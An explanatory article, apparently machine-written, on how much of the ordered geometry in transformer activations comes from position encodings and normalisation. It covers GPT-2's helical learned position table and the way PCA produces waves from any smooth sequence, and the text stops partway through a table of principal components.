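# How much of the ordered geometry in transformers comes from position encodings and normalisation

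## Position encodings, normalisation and what it means for them to explain a shape

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers and changes those numbers step by step to predict what comes next. An activation is the list for one piece of text at one point in the computation. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so a collection of activations has a shape, which researchers can project onto a page to look at.

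In ordered geometry, the order of some quantity runs along a curve or surface in a model's activations. For example, the twelve months lie round a circle in calendar order, whole numbers wind along a helix, and successive positions in a text trace a smooth wave. These shapes sometimes reflect what the model has learned, but they may also come from two components of the transformer. Position encodings, which supply word order, may put a curve into the activations before the model computes anything. Normalisation, which rescales activations, confines its output to a sphere or something close to one. Judging how much of the order comes from these components requires knowing what they do and what it means for them to produce a shape.

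### The parts of a transformer

The network first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers; Meta's LLaMA-7B uses 4,096. Each token then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in this additive form. This matters for geometry because a pattern that enters the stream at the start stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

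Each layer has two parts. A small feed-forward network works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The inner product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key is a score for how much token *i* takes from token *j*. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

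$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. A layer runs several of these computations, or heads, side by side.

Models that generate text add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. Without the mask, a model being trained to predict the next token could copy it from the input.

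The remaining component is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses a variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the residual stream after each addition. GPT-2 and LLaMA are pre-norm, meaning that attention and the feed-forward network each work on a normalised copy while the stream itself stays unnormalised until the end. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, measured the stream in both models and found that its vectors grew longer from layer to layer and shrank after the final normalisation. So a claim that activations lie on a sphere may hold for the normalised copy but not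 for the stream.

### Where word order comes from

Without a mask or position encodings, attention ignores word order. The score between "dog" and "bites" depends only on the vectors for those two words, so each word gets the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves this in general by following a shuffled input through the network. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the table of scores in the same way. Softmax works on each row of that table separately, so each token still puts the same weights on the same values, and the feed-forward part also processes each token separately. The layer therefore produces the same outputs in shuffled order, and the same argument applies to the next layer. This property is called permutation equivariance.

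Cirrincione states the theorem for every transformer without a positional signal, which is too broad. The proof assumes that each token can attend to all the others, and a causal mask breaks that assumption, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) had already shown. With two tokens, the first can attend only to itself and the second can attend to both, so swapping them changes which tokens each one can attend to.

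Designers have still mostly preferred to supply position explicitly. One way is to add a vector to each token at the bottom of the network. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sinusoids, pairs of sines and cosines of the position with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. The vectors can also come from a position table, a learned matrix with one vector per position, as in GPT-2. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) notes that nothing in the form of such a table ties neighbouring rows to each other, yet GPT-2's table formed a helix during training. Vaswani and colleagues tried both sinusoids and a table and got nearly identical results.

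Other methods leave the token vectors unchanged and encode position inside attention. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of coordinates of each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so position enters the score only through the distance between the two tokens. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance from each score. In a head with a slope of 1/2, this lowers the score of a key six tokens back by 3. Press and colleagues point out that both methods leave the values untouched, so neither writes an explicit position signal into the residual stream. GPT-2's architecture adds position vectors to the stream, so a plot of its stream contains them. If a plot of a RoPE model's stream shows a position curve, the curve must have arisen less directly.

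A model can also use no position encoding and rely on the rest of the network for information about position. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 does this in part. Its layers that attend across the whole text have no position encoding, and they alternate with layers of another kind that favour recent tokens (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026, *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*).

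### How a picture comes out of thousands of dimensions

Most pictures of ordered geometry come from principal component analysis (PCA), because we can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the plot shows the vectors' positions along the first two or three.

Suppose a model represented the seasons as spring (1, 0, 5), summer (0, 1, 5), autumn (−1, 0, 5) and winter (0, −1, 5). PCA begins by subtracting the mean, which is (0, 0, 5). The third coordinate is then zero for all four seasons, so it has no effect on the result. The other two each have a sum of squares of 2, and a plot of them shows four points evenly spaced around a circle.

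The Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors, holds the same information. For the centred seasons it is:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| autumn | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| winter | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2, (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, and its other eigenvalues are zero. Multiplying these two eigenvectors by the square roots of their eigenvalues recovers the PCA coordinates of the seasons. The Gram matrix therefore fixes the shape up to rotation and reflection, so anything that determines the inner products also determines the shape. The inner product of two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model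 representations* that when the statistics of a cyclic set of words have this property, the PCA coordinates of their word vectors are sines and cosines.

The routine choice of whether to subtract the mean can also change the plot a lot. Ning and colleagues don't subtract it, so that the origin stays in place. If we did the same with the seasons, the third coordinate, which has a sum of squares of 100, would become the first component, and a two-dimensional plot would show the seasons on a straight line.

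### Circles, helices and one-dimensional manifolds

Activations form a circle when they lie in a plane at a constant distance from a centre and their angle grows evenly with the quantity they represent. For a quantity *n* with period *T*, the coordinates are *r* cos(2π*n*/*T*) and *r* sin(2π*n*/*T*). A helix has an extra coordinate that grows in proportion to *n*, so the points climb as they turn. Several circles can share this extra coordinate. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes how Kantamneni and Tegmark found whole numbers on a "generalised helix" with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in three mid-sized language models. Real activations fit these formulas only roughly. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an ideal helix captured 69% of the variance in how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents the number of characters in a line of text.

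Circles and helices are both one-dimensional manifolds, meaning curves on which a single continuous number fixes the location, however many dimensions the curve bends through. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Modell and colleagues formalise this by treating a concept as a set of values with distances between them. If the values map to activations continuously and one-to-one, the activations form a manifold with the same topology as the concept, so a cyclic concept gives a closed loop.

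Continuity is hard to establish from a few points, and the weekdays, the standard example of a circle, provide only seven. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an activation along it in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a weekday by at most about 6 degrees round the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time ("very rainy") produced shifts of similar size, so the gaps did not seem to represent times between days. The circle correctly describes how the seven points are arranged, but the curve between them is a product of the fitting.

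### Imposed and favoured geometry

A component can be responsible for a shape in two ways, which are often confused. One is imposed geometry, which appears whatever the weights are. LayerNorm is the clearest example. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states as a lemma that LayerNorm's output lies on an ellipsoid, and training cannot move it off. Fixed sinusoidal encodings are another example, since each sine and cosine pair traces a circle as the position advances.

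Favoured geometry is geometry that training tends to find because the architecture makes it easy to form or useful, though the same architecture could have weights that don't show it. A learned position table starts as random numbers and could hold any arrangement. Cirrincione proves that, under mild conditions, the best possible table gives every position a different vector, but those vectors could lie in any order. Outside a simplified model of training, it is still a conjecture that nearby positions should get nearby vectors. A smooth curve in a learned table is therefore one arrangement the table allows, and it is there because of training.

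In practice the boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small transformers with a causal mask and no position encoding on tasks such as three-digit addition, and compared them with the same networks at their random starting weights. For each token, they measured how often, in pairs of tokens up to that point, the nearer token had the more similar activation. Chance would give 0.5. In the untrained addition networks the score was 0.47 before any attention and 0.99 after one layer. The score rises because attention with ordinary random weights is spread almost evenly, so the twentieth token's output is a mean of twenty values and the twenty-first token's is a mean of the same twenty plus one.

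For most purposes, the architecture does impose this pattern. But the pattern disappeared when Zuo and colleagues drew the starting weights with an unusually large mean and spread, so it holds for the usual starting weights and not for all weights. Training also weakened it in the addition networks, which scored 0.85 in their last layer after training, compared with 1.00 for the random ones. Dawes and colleagues found that training strengthened the similarity between neighbours in models of up to 350 million parameters that alternate local attention with global attention lacking a position encoding. The similarity was already present before training, so in that design the architecture imposes a weak version of the pattern and makes a stronger one more likely to develop in training.

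### Other things that produce order

The statistics of the data may be enough to produce ordered geometry. Karkada and colleagues find the circle of months in simple word vectors, which are trained only on which words occur near which in Wikipedia and involve no attention or position encoding.

The demands of the task may also explain the shape. A model that breaks lines at a fixed width needs some record of how many characters it has written. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* deleted the three main components of the character-count curve from Llama-3.1-8B, and line-breaking errors rose greatly, while deleting three random directions had almost no effect. The model evidently uses the curve, so the task is a plausible but unproven cause of it.

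The plotting method can also distort the geometry. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) repeats each visual finding with PCA and two nonlinear methods, UMAP and t-SNE, on the reasoning that a real structure should appear in all three. This catches distortions specific to one method but not those shared by all three. Even an accurate plot cannot identify what caused a pattern. Ning and colleagues see a pattern across positions in LLaMA-7B and say they cannot tell from the plots whether it comes from RoPE, from the growing number of earlier tokens that attention combines, or from both.

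### Three tests

Separating these causes takes comparisons between networks. Three questions do most of the work:

1. Is the shape there with random weights?
2. Does it go when someone removes the component?
3. Does it appear in systems that never had the component?

If a shape appears in a transformer with random weights, it does not need to be learned. For example, transformers tend to draw more on the beginning and end of a text than on its middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) finds this U-shaped bias in GPT-2 and Qwen2 architectures before any training, and finds that it persists through training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons with randomised networks should be routine. Its title refers to an experiment in which a dead fish in a brain scanner appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis did not correct for the number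 of comparisons. The paper's similar demonstration uses BERT, an early transformer, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from activations, still had some success at distinguishing favourable sentences from unfavourable ones.

A negative result on this test is less informative than it looks. A position table filled with random numbers has no order, so the test will miss every shape that a position table only makes more likely.

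The removal test can catch those, but "removal" covers two different experiments. Cutting a component out of a finished model is quick, but the other weights developed with that component in place, so the cut may cause general damage that destroys a shape the component had little to do with. Training a new model without the component is cleaner but takes far more compute. Even in a retrained model, a shape can survive because something else takes over the job, as the causal mask can when the position encoding is removed. Survival therefore shows that the component was not necessary, but the component may still have contributed to the shape in the original model.

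The widest comparison is with systems that never had the component. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one step at a time without attention, to predict the output of known random processes. All the trained networks developed essentially the same geometry, which was absent from randomly initialised ones. In that case, a transformer's position encoding explains little of the geometry. However, different causes can produce the same shape. For example, sinusoidal encodings make neighbouring positions similar, and so does a causal mask with no encoding.

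### Why the origin of a shape matters

Interpretability researchers now use shapes in a network's activations as one of their main kinds of evidence about what it computes. A shape supports a claim about computation only to the extent that the shape would be less likely if the claim were false. Geometry fixed by the architecture doesn't support such a claim, because it would be there even if the model had learned nothing relevant. For example, LayerNorm places its outputs on an ellipsoid whatever the model has learned, so finding them there is evidence only about LayerNorm. The distinction also matters for steering a model by moving its activations along a fitted curve, which relies on the rest of the network using that curve.

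A learned shape is better evidence, but it can still mislead. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model holds the months on a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving half-way round the circle. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the relevant part of the model's state from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

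A model can use a shape that originates in its architecture, so assuming that such a shape has no function is the opposite error. In the models that Dawes and colleagues trained, the similarity between neighbouring tokens originates in local attention, which averages over a window. The trained query and key matrices then pick up that similarity, and the global layers use it to give recent tokens more weight.

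## The helix in GPT-2's table of learned positions

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is a convenient first case because its position table is part of the published weights, so anyone can see the helix without running the model. In GPT-2 small, the table has 1,024 rows, one for each position the model can handle, and each row holds 768 numbers.

Training arranged the rows of GPT-2's position table in a helix. A table written by hand could instead store the position in the first number of each row and set the other 767 to zero, leaving them free for the token vectors. Its rows would lie on a straight line. A helix has linear-algebraic properties that suit attention well, but the evidence that GPT-2 uses them is mixed.

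### What the table looks like

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, measured the similarity between every pair of rows in GPT-2's table and found a periodic pattern. Ning and colleagues credit the helix to two later pieces, Adam Scherlis's *An Exploration of GPT-2's Embedding Weights* (2022) and Adam Yedidia's *GPT-2's Positional Embedding Matrix Is a Helix* (2023). Scherlis plotted single columns of the table against position and saw vaguely sinusoidal curves, or perhaps something closer to triangle waves. Yedidia ran PCA on the rows and found that, in GPT-2 small, three dimensions held about 90% of the variance. In those dimensions, the rows formed a helix running from the first positions to the last.

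A helix accounts for the two earlier observations. Suppose that, in suitable axes, row *t* is (*r* cos θ*t*, *r* sin θ*t*, *ct*). Any single column of the table is then a mixture of these three quantities, which makes it a sine wave on a slope. The inner product of rows *s* and *t* is

$$p(s)\cdot p(t)=r^2\cos\theta(s-t)+c^2st$$

and its first term rises and falls once per turn as the two positions move apart.

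Yedidia compared nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers had trained on a public dataset. Eight had a clear helix in their position tables. The exception was gpt2-xl, OpenAI's largest, whose helix is faint, and nobody seems to know why. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. Since all nine models follow the GPT-2 design, the number of loops must depend on training.

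The OpenAI helices are also irregular at the beginning. Removing the first 100 rows eliminates the irregularity, and three dimensions then capture noticeably more of the variance, so the early rows must partly use other dimensions. PCA on those 100 rows alone shows them widely spaced, which may mean the model distinguishes the first few tokens more sharply. Removing the first 100 rows barely changes the Stanford tables. Rows 0 and 1,023, the first and the last, lie off the curve.

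The pattern also extends beyond three dimensions. Ning and colleagues ran 128 passages from old books through GPT-2 Large and averaged the activations over passages and middle layers, which left mainly the effect of position. They plotted every pair of the first six principal components, and each plot showed a clear pattern across positions. A single helix would need only three components, so the extra ones are consistent with a position table that contains waves at several frequencies. However, PCA can produce waves from almost any smooth sequence, so a wavy plot doesn't establish that the table's rows rotate.

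### Looking back a fixed number of tokens

The main explanation for the helix starts from the fact that much of language depends on relative position. A head that joins "New" to "York" has to attend to the previous token, whether the pair is at positions 6 and 7 or at 806 and 807. But the table gives only absolute positions, and the head has to use the same query and key matrices throughout the text.

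They can do so if one matrix *M* moves every row of the table forward by *N* places:

$$p(t+N)=M\,p(t)\quad\text{for all } t$$

If the key matrix applies *M*, the key of the token at position *j* looks like the vector for position *j* + *N*, and its score with the query at position *i* is *p*(*i*) · *p*(*j* + *N*). If all the rows have the same length, the score is largest when *j* + *N* = *i*, so each token attends to the one *N* places back.

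To find the tables that satisfy the equation, we only need to consider a single step. If a matrix *A* moves every row forward by one place, then *M* = *A*^*N* moves every row forward by *N* places. The first row and *A* determine the whole table, since *p*(*t*) = *A*^*t* *p*(0).

Each multiplication by *A* scales the component of *p*(0) along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue λ, so after *t* steps the component has changed by a factor of λ^*t*. An eigenvalue of 1.01 makes the component about 26,000 times larger by the end of a table of 1,024 rows, and one of 0.99 makes it about 29,000 times smaller. A component that neither grows nor shrinks needs an eigenvalue of size exactly 1. An eigenvalue of 1 leaves the component constant, −1 flips its sign at each step, and a complex pair, cos θ ± *i* sin θ, rotates a plane through the angle θ at each step. A table that stays within bounds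 without fading is therefore a sum of rotations, with the constant counting as a rotation through zero degrees and the sign flip as a half-turn. Vaswani and colleagues chose their fixed sinusoids partly because they have this property.

A single rotation repeats, so if the circle takes 100 positions to complete, positions 3 and 103 get the same vector. A slow drift along a further axis separates them and turns the circle into a helix. The drift lies just outside the bounded family because its coordinate grows by *c* at every step without limit. But the growth is linear in *t*, not exponential, so a small *c* is harmless over 1,024 rows. If some coordinate always equals 1, a matrix can produce the drift by adding *c* times that coordinate at each step. The biases in GPT-2's attention layers can have the same effect. A second rotation, too slow to complete a turn within the table, would also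 keep the positions distinct.

A small example shows the mechanism at work. Take a quarter-turn per position, a drift of 0.1 and a constant coordinate:

$$p(t)=(\cos 90^\circ t,\ \sin 90^\circ t,\ 0.1t,\ 1),\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0.1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The token at position 5 has the query (0, 1, 0.5, 1) and is looking for the token one place back. Its scores are:

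| Key position *j* | *p*(*j*) | Key, *A p*(*j*) | Score with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.1, 1) | 2.05 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0.1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0.2, 1) | 1.10 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0.2, 1) | (0, −1, 0.3, 1) | 0.15 |
| 3 | (0, −1, 0.3, 1) | (1, 0, 0.4, 1) | 1.20 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0.4, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5, 1) | 2.25 |
| 5 | (0, 1, 0.5, 1) | (−1, 0, 0.6, 1) | 1.30 |

Position 4 gets the highest score, as it should. Position 0 comes close because it is exactly one turn further back, and without the drift both would score 2. The gap is only 0.2, but if the query and key matrices scale all the scores by a factor of 40, it becomes 8, and softmax then gives position 4 almost 3,000 times the weight of position 0. Position 8 would have scored higher, at 2.45, but the causal mask excludes it.

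The drift has to be slow. In this example, the third coordinate outweighs the rotation from position 101 onwards and each token attends to itself, unless the key matrix scales that coordinate down.

### The cost of a straight line

Without the two rotating coordinates, the rows become (0.1*t*, 1), which lie on a straight line. The lower right corner of *A* still moves each row forward by one place. A line therefore also has a fixed look-back map, so ruling it out in favour of a helix requires a different argument.

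One problem with the line is that the scores no longer peak in the right place. The score between positions *i* and *j* is 0.01*i*(*j* + 1) + 1, which increases with *j*, so the latest visible token always gets the highest score. A head could get a peak at the right distance if the rows also stored *t*², but that value would exceed a million at position 1,023.

Even without the square, a line needs long vectors. If the model can tell neighbouring positions apart only when their vectors differ by at least one unit, a line of 1,024 positions must be at least 1,023 units long. Even if the line is centred on the origin, the vectors at its ends are about 511 units long. A helix with 100 positions per turn needs a radius of about 16 units. If it climbs one unit per turn to keep successive turns apart, its longest vector is about 17 units, a thirtieth of what the line requires.

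The position vector's length matters because the model adds this vector to the token vector in the residual stream, and the first LayerNorm rescales the sum. If the position vector were 500 units long, almost nothing of the token vector would remain after rescaling. Any penalty on large weights during training would also favour the more compact curve. Testing whether LayerNorm bends the line into a helix would require models without it.

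When a table of positions is short, its vectors can form a line without the ends being far from the middle. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a tiny transformer, with vectors of only two numbers and a table of eight positions, that learned to report the most recent even number in a sequence. Its position vectors gradually formed a line over the course of training, with position 0 at the bottom and position 7 at the top. The ends of this line are only three and a half steps from the middle. A line also suits the task, because finding the most recent item requires a score that increases with position, which a line provides.

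### What GPT-2 does with its table

That a helix would make look-back easy doesn't mean GPT-2 uses it for look-back. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out from the weights alone how the table affects the first attention layer of GPT-2 small. The input to that layer at position *i* is a token vector *e*ᵢ plus a position vector *p*ᵢ, which LayerNorm divides by a measure of its spread, σᵢ. Multiplying out the attention score gives six terms:

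$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_i^\top We_j+p_i^\top Wp_j+p_i^\top We_j+e_i^\top Wp_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b^\top e_j+b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here *W* combines the query and key matrices of one head, and *b* comes from the bias in its queries.

Two of these terms depend on position without comparing tokens. The last, *b*ᵀ*p*ⱼ, rises steadily with *j*, so later tokens score higher, much as they do under ALiBi's distance penalty. The term *p*ᵢᵀ*Wp*ⱼ oscillates and is also high for tokens close to *i*. These look like the helix's drift and rotation. When the two terms are added and passed through softmax, most of the weight falls on the nearest tokens and the oscillation almost vanishes.

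Kamoda and colleagues then tested the prediction on real text, for tokens at position 500. Head 7 matched it closely. In head 1, the tokens mostly attended to themselves, because the head's scores for comparing tokens run from about −50 to 100 while its position scores stay between −40 and 0. So some first-layer heads use the table, but it gives them a general preference for recent tokens, which is much looser than looking back exactly *N* places.

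An experiment on GPT-2 small further weakens the case for exact look-back. Averaging the table's rows in groups of ten gives ten consecutive positions the same vector, yet the model's output hardly changes. Performance begins to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. The heads that most consistently attend to the previous token, in the third, fourth and fifth layers, still do so. They seem to get fine positional detail from earlier layers, which use the causal mask. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the strongest of these heads, even with the original table.

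A few heads in the first layer do depend on the fine detail of the table. Averaging matters for heads 4 and 7, and head 7 is the one whose attention Kamoda and colleagues predicted well from the weights. On this evidence, the table gives GPT-2 a token's approximate position, and the model finds the exact neighbour largely by other means. The look-back argument shows why a helix is convenient, but it can't fully explain why GPT-2 has one.

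### Keeping position and token apart

GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token vector, and the two can't always be recovered from their sum. Later layers can recover both if the position vectors and token vectors lie in perpendicular subspaces, because projecting onto one subspace then removes the vector in the other.

GPT-2's token vectors and position vectors are close to perpendicular. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the largest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector is 0.15, which comes from a "glitch token", an oddity of the vocabulary. High dimension alone would make the two sets nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, and the largest value among some 50 million random pairs would be close to 0.2.

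The directions the vectors occupy provide better evidence. About 30 directions capture the position table of GPT-2 small very well, and they line up mainly with the directions in which the token vectors vary least. The strongest of them are concentrated on roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates. Random vectors would not be arranged this way. The arrangement comes close to giving position its own coordinates, as if GPT-2 appended the position vector to the token vector instead of adding it. However, the separation isn't complete. Scherlis noticed that the token vectors vary less in the coordinates that position uses but have large averages there, and had no explanation for this.

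The rest of the first layer fits this division. The feed-forward network is nearly insensitive to the main position directions. In the decomposition by Kamoda and colleagues, the two terms that compare tokens with positions contribute less to the attention weights than the terms that compare tokens with tokens and positions with positions. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) extends the separation of position and context from the table to the activations of later layers.

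Gibson also offers a reason why the position vectors should have a steady length, as they roughly do after the first 100 positions in GPT-2 small, medium and large. LayerNorm divides the sum of the token vector *e* and the position vector *p* by its length, up to a constant. If the two are perpendicular, that length is √(|*e*|² + |*p*|²). Suppose a token vector has length 3. With a position vector of length 4, the sum has length 5, and the token's component is 0.6 of that length. With a position vector of length 40, it would be only 0.07, so the first layer would receive a much weaker signal from the same word at one position than at another. When |*p*| is constant, the divisor depends only on the token, so position no longer changes the strength of the token's signal. Position vectors on a circle centred on the origin have constant length, and those on a slowly climbing helix nearly do,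 but those along a long straight line do not.

### Other learned tables

If a learned position table were enough to produce a helix, every model with such a table should have one. Wang and Chen compared GPT-2 with BERT and RoBERTa, which have no causal mask and learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. They fitted a linear regression to predict the position from each row of the table, over 512 positions, and a classifier to predict which of two rows comes later. They ran the same tests on the fixed sinusoids.

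| Position vectors | Average error in reading the position | Errors in ordering two positions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |

BERT's table is far noisier than GPT-2's. Neighbouring rows are similar, but Wang and Chen saw no regular pattern over longer distances, and the table's variance is spread over many more dimensions. They suggest that BERT needs only rough information about which words are nearby because it uses the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2 uses only the preceding words and needs more precise positions. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their data and training settings. Batch size may matter too. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's batch size of 256 instead of 8,192, its table looked much like BERT's.

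RoBERTa's table could still have waves in some of its dimensions even though its similarities show no visible period. Kamoda and colleagues cite Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), who found that the table contains learned sinusoidal waves and that these help RoBERTa attend to nearby tokens.

The differences between the tables have a modest effect in practice. Wang and Chen put each one into a small, otherwise untrained classifier and trained it on six text classification tasks. The average accuracy was 79.7% with GPT-2's table, 78.7% with BERT's and 78.0% with random vectors. The fixed sinusoids did about as well as GPT-2's table, at 79.8%.

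Results from small models with a causal mask are also mixed. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* finds a helix in a network with just two attention layers and no feed-forward networks, so a helix can form without many layers or feed-forward networks. The inner product of two rows first falls as the positions move apart and then oscillates, which matches the formula for a helix.

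Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a 12-layer model with 89 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and took snapshots of its table of 256 positions during training. Neighbouring rows came to have similar values in most columns, and the similarity between rows fell off with distance. But the columns were much rougher than sinusoids, and Halvdansson concludes that the learned table is substantially different from the fixed sinusoidal one. Halvdansson didn't plot principal components, so a helix could have gone unnoticed. Still, a learned table can evidently be smooth enough to work without closely resembling a set of sinusoids.

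### Moving a sentence along the table

GPT-2 has not learned to treat position as purely relative, because how well it handles a sentence depends on which position rows the sentence receives. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested this by changing only the row numbers. A ten-token sentence might receive rows 101 to 110 instead of 1 to 10, with no extra text before it. The models had to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 got much worse at this as the shift grew, as did BART and OPT, two model families from Meta, while RoBERTa declined less. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they had no shift.

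On six other language tasks, OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters also behaved erratically when the starting position was shifted, and the larger models seemed more affected. For many prompts, accuracy was highest at a starting position other than zero.

This counts against the idea that the helix gives GPT-2 a clean encoding of relative position. The position terms that Kamoda and colleagues isolated could in principle still work when all positions shift together. Shifting a steadily rising term adds the same amount to every token's score, which softmax ignores, and the query and key matrices can match a rotation so that only the distance between two tokens affects the score. But the trained matrices need not match the rotation exactly, and the model as a whole clearly depends on absolute position too.

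The test is harsher than it may appear. In training, a token at position 101 always had about a hundred tokens before it. In the shifted sentence it has almost none, so the table and the causal mask give the network conflicting evidence about where it is. Sinha and colleagues think this mismatch is the likely reason the models with a causal mask did worst. They also kept a special token at the start of the sentence, which improved the results but can't remove the conflict. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, a large shift also moves a short sentence out of the first 100 rows, the irregular end of the helix, and into a part of the table with a different shape.

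Sinha and colleagues also cite Wang and Chen for the claim that learned tables fail to capture absolute or relative position. This fairly summarises what Wang and Chen found for BERT, but they found close to the opposite for GPT-2. GPT-2's table holds accurate positions in an easily readable form, and Sinha and colleagues' own results show that the rest of the network doesn't treat those positions as interchangeable.

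### What comes from the architecture and what from training

GPT-2 adds its table of learned positions to the residual stream, so a helix in a plot of its activations comes largely from the table rather than from computation on the text.

The architecture does not set the shape of the table, because it supplies only 1,024 free vectors. The last of them, row 1,023, serves as a natural control because it has the same architecture as the other rows but is trained differently. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so it is never trained to predict what follows the last one, and no later token can attend to it. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that row 1,023 is an outlier because it is undertrained. Its variance is unusually low, and its position scores are flat where those of the neighbouring rows form a wave. In the two-layer model, the same row sits near the origin, away from the helix.

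BERT provides a similar comparison, since it was trained on sequences of only 128 tokens for nine-tenths of its steps, and Wang and Chen found a visible break in its table at exactly that position. Row 0 of GPT-2's table is off the curve for the opposite reason, since training seems to have given it a special function. Kamoda and colleagues find that the row's exceptionally high variance, together with LayerNorm, can make the first token attract a great deal of attention. A head can then place its attention weight there when no other token is more relevant.

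It is less certain what in training produces the waves. They may come from the need to represent relative position, or the statistics of text may be enough. Cirrincione shows that when the statistics of the corpus change smoothly from one position to the next, fixed sinusoids are the best possible arrangement for matching a given set of distances between positions. That argument doesn't involve attending to earlier positions. Both explanations predict smooth, wave-like tables, so the helix isn't evidence for one over the other.

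GPT-2's design favours a helix. Attention works through fixed linear maps, and the position vectors have to share a limited space with the tokens, so a compact, regularly turning curve is a good solution. The pressure towards it can't be very strong, because gpt2-xl has the same design as the smaller GPT-2 models but largely lacks a helix.

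## Waves that principal component analysis finds in any smooth sequence

The best-known pictures of GPT-2's helix are PCA plots, and PCA can produce a helix from data that contain no rotation. It only takes a sequence in which nearby items resemble each other more than distant ones do. Statisticians, geneticists, economists and neuroscientists have encountered this effect, and some had already published explanations of the waves.

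### A helix drawn from a staircase

An example sequence has eight positions with seven coordinates each. Position 1 is all zeros, and each later position turns one more zero into a one, so position 2 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), position 3 is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and position 8 is all ones. Each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the squared distance between two positions is the number of steps between them.

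The principal components of this staircase are exact cosines. The coordinate of position *t* on component *k* is proportional to cos(π*k*(*t* − ½)/8), which gives these values (the sign of a component is arbitrary):

| Position | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.26 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −1.07 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
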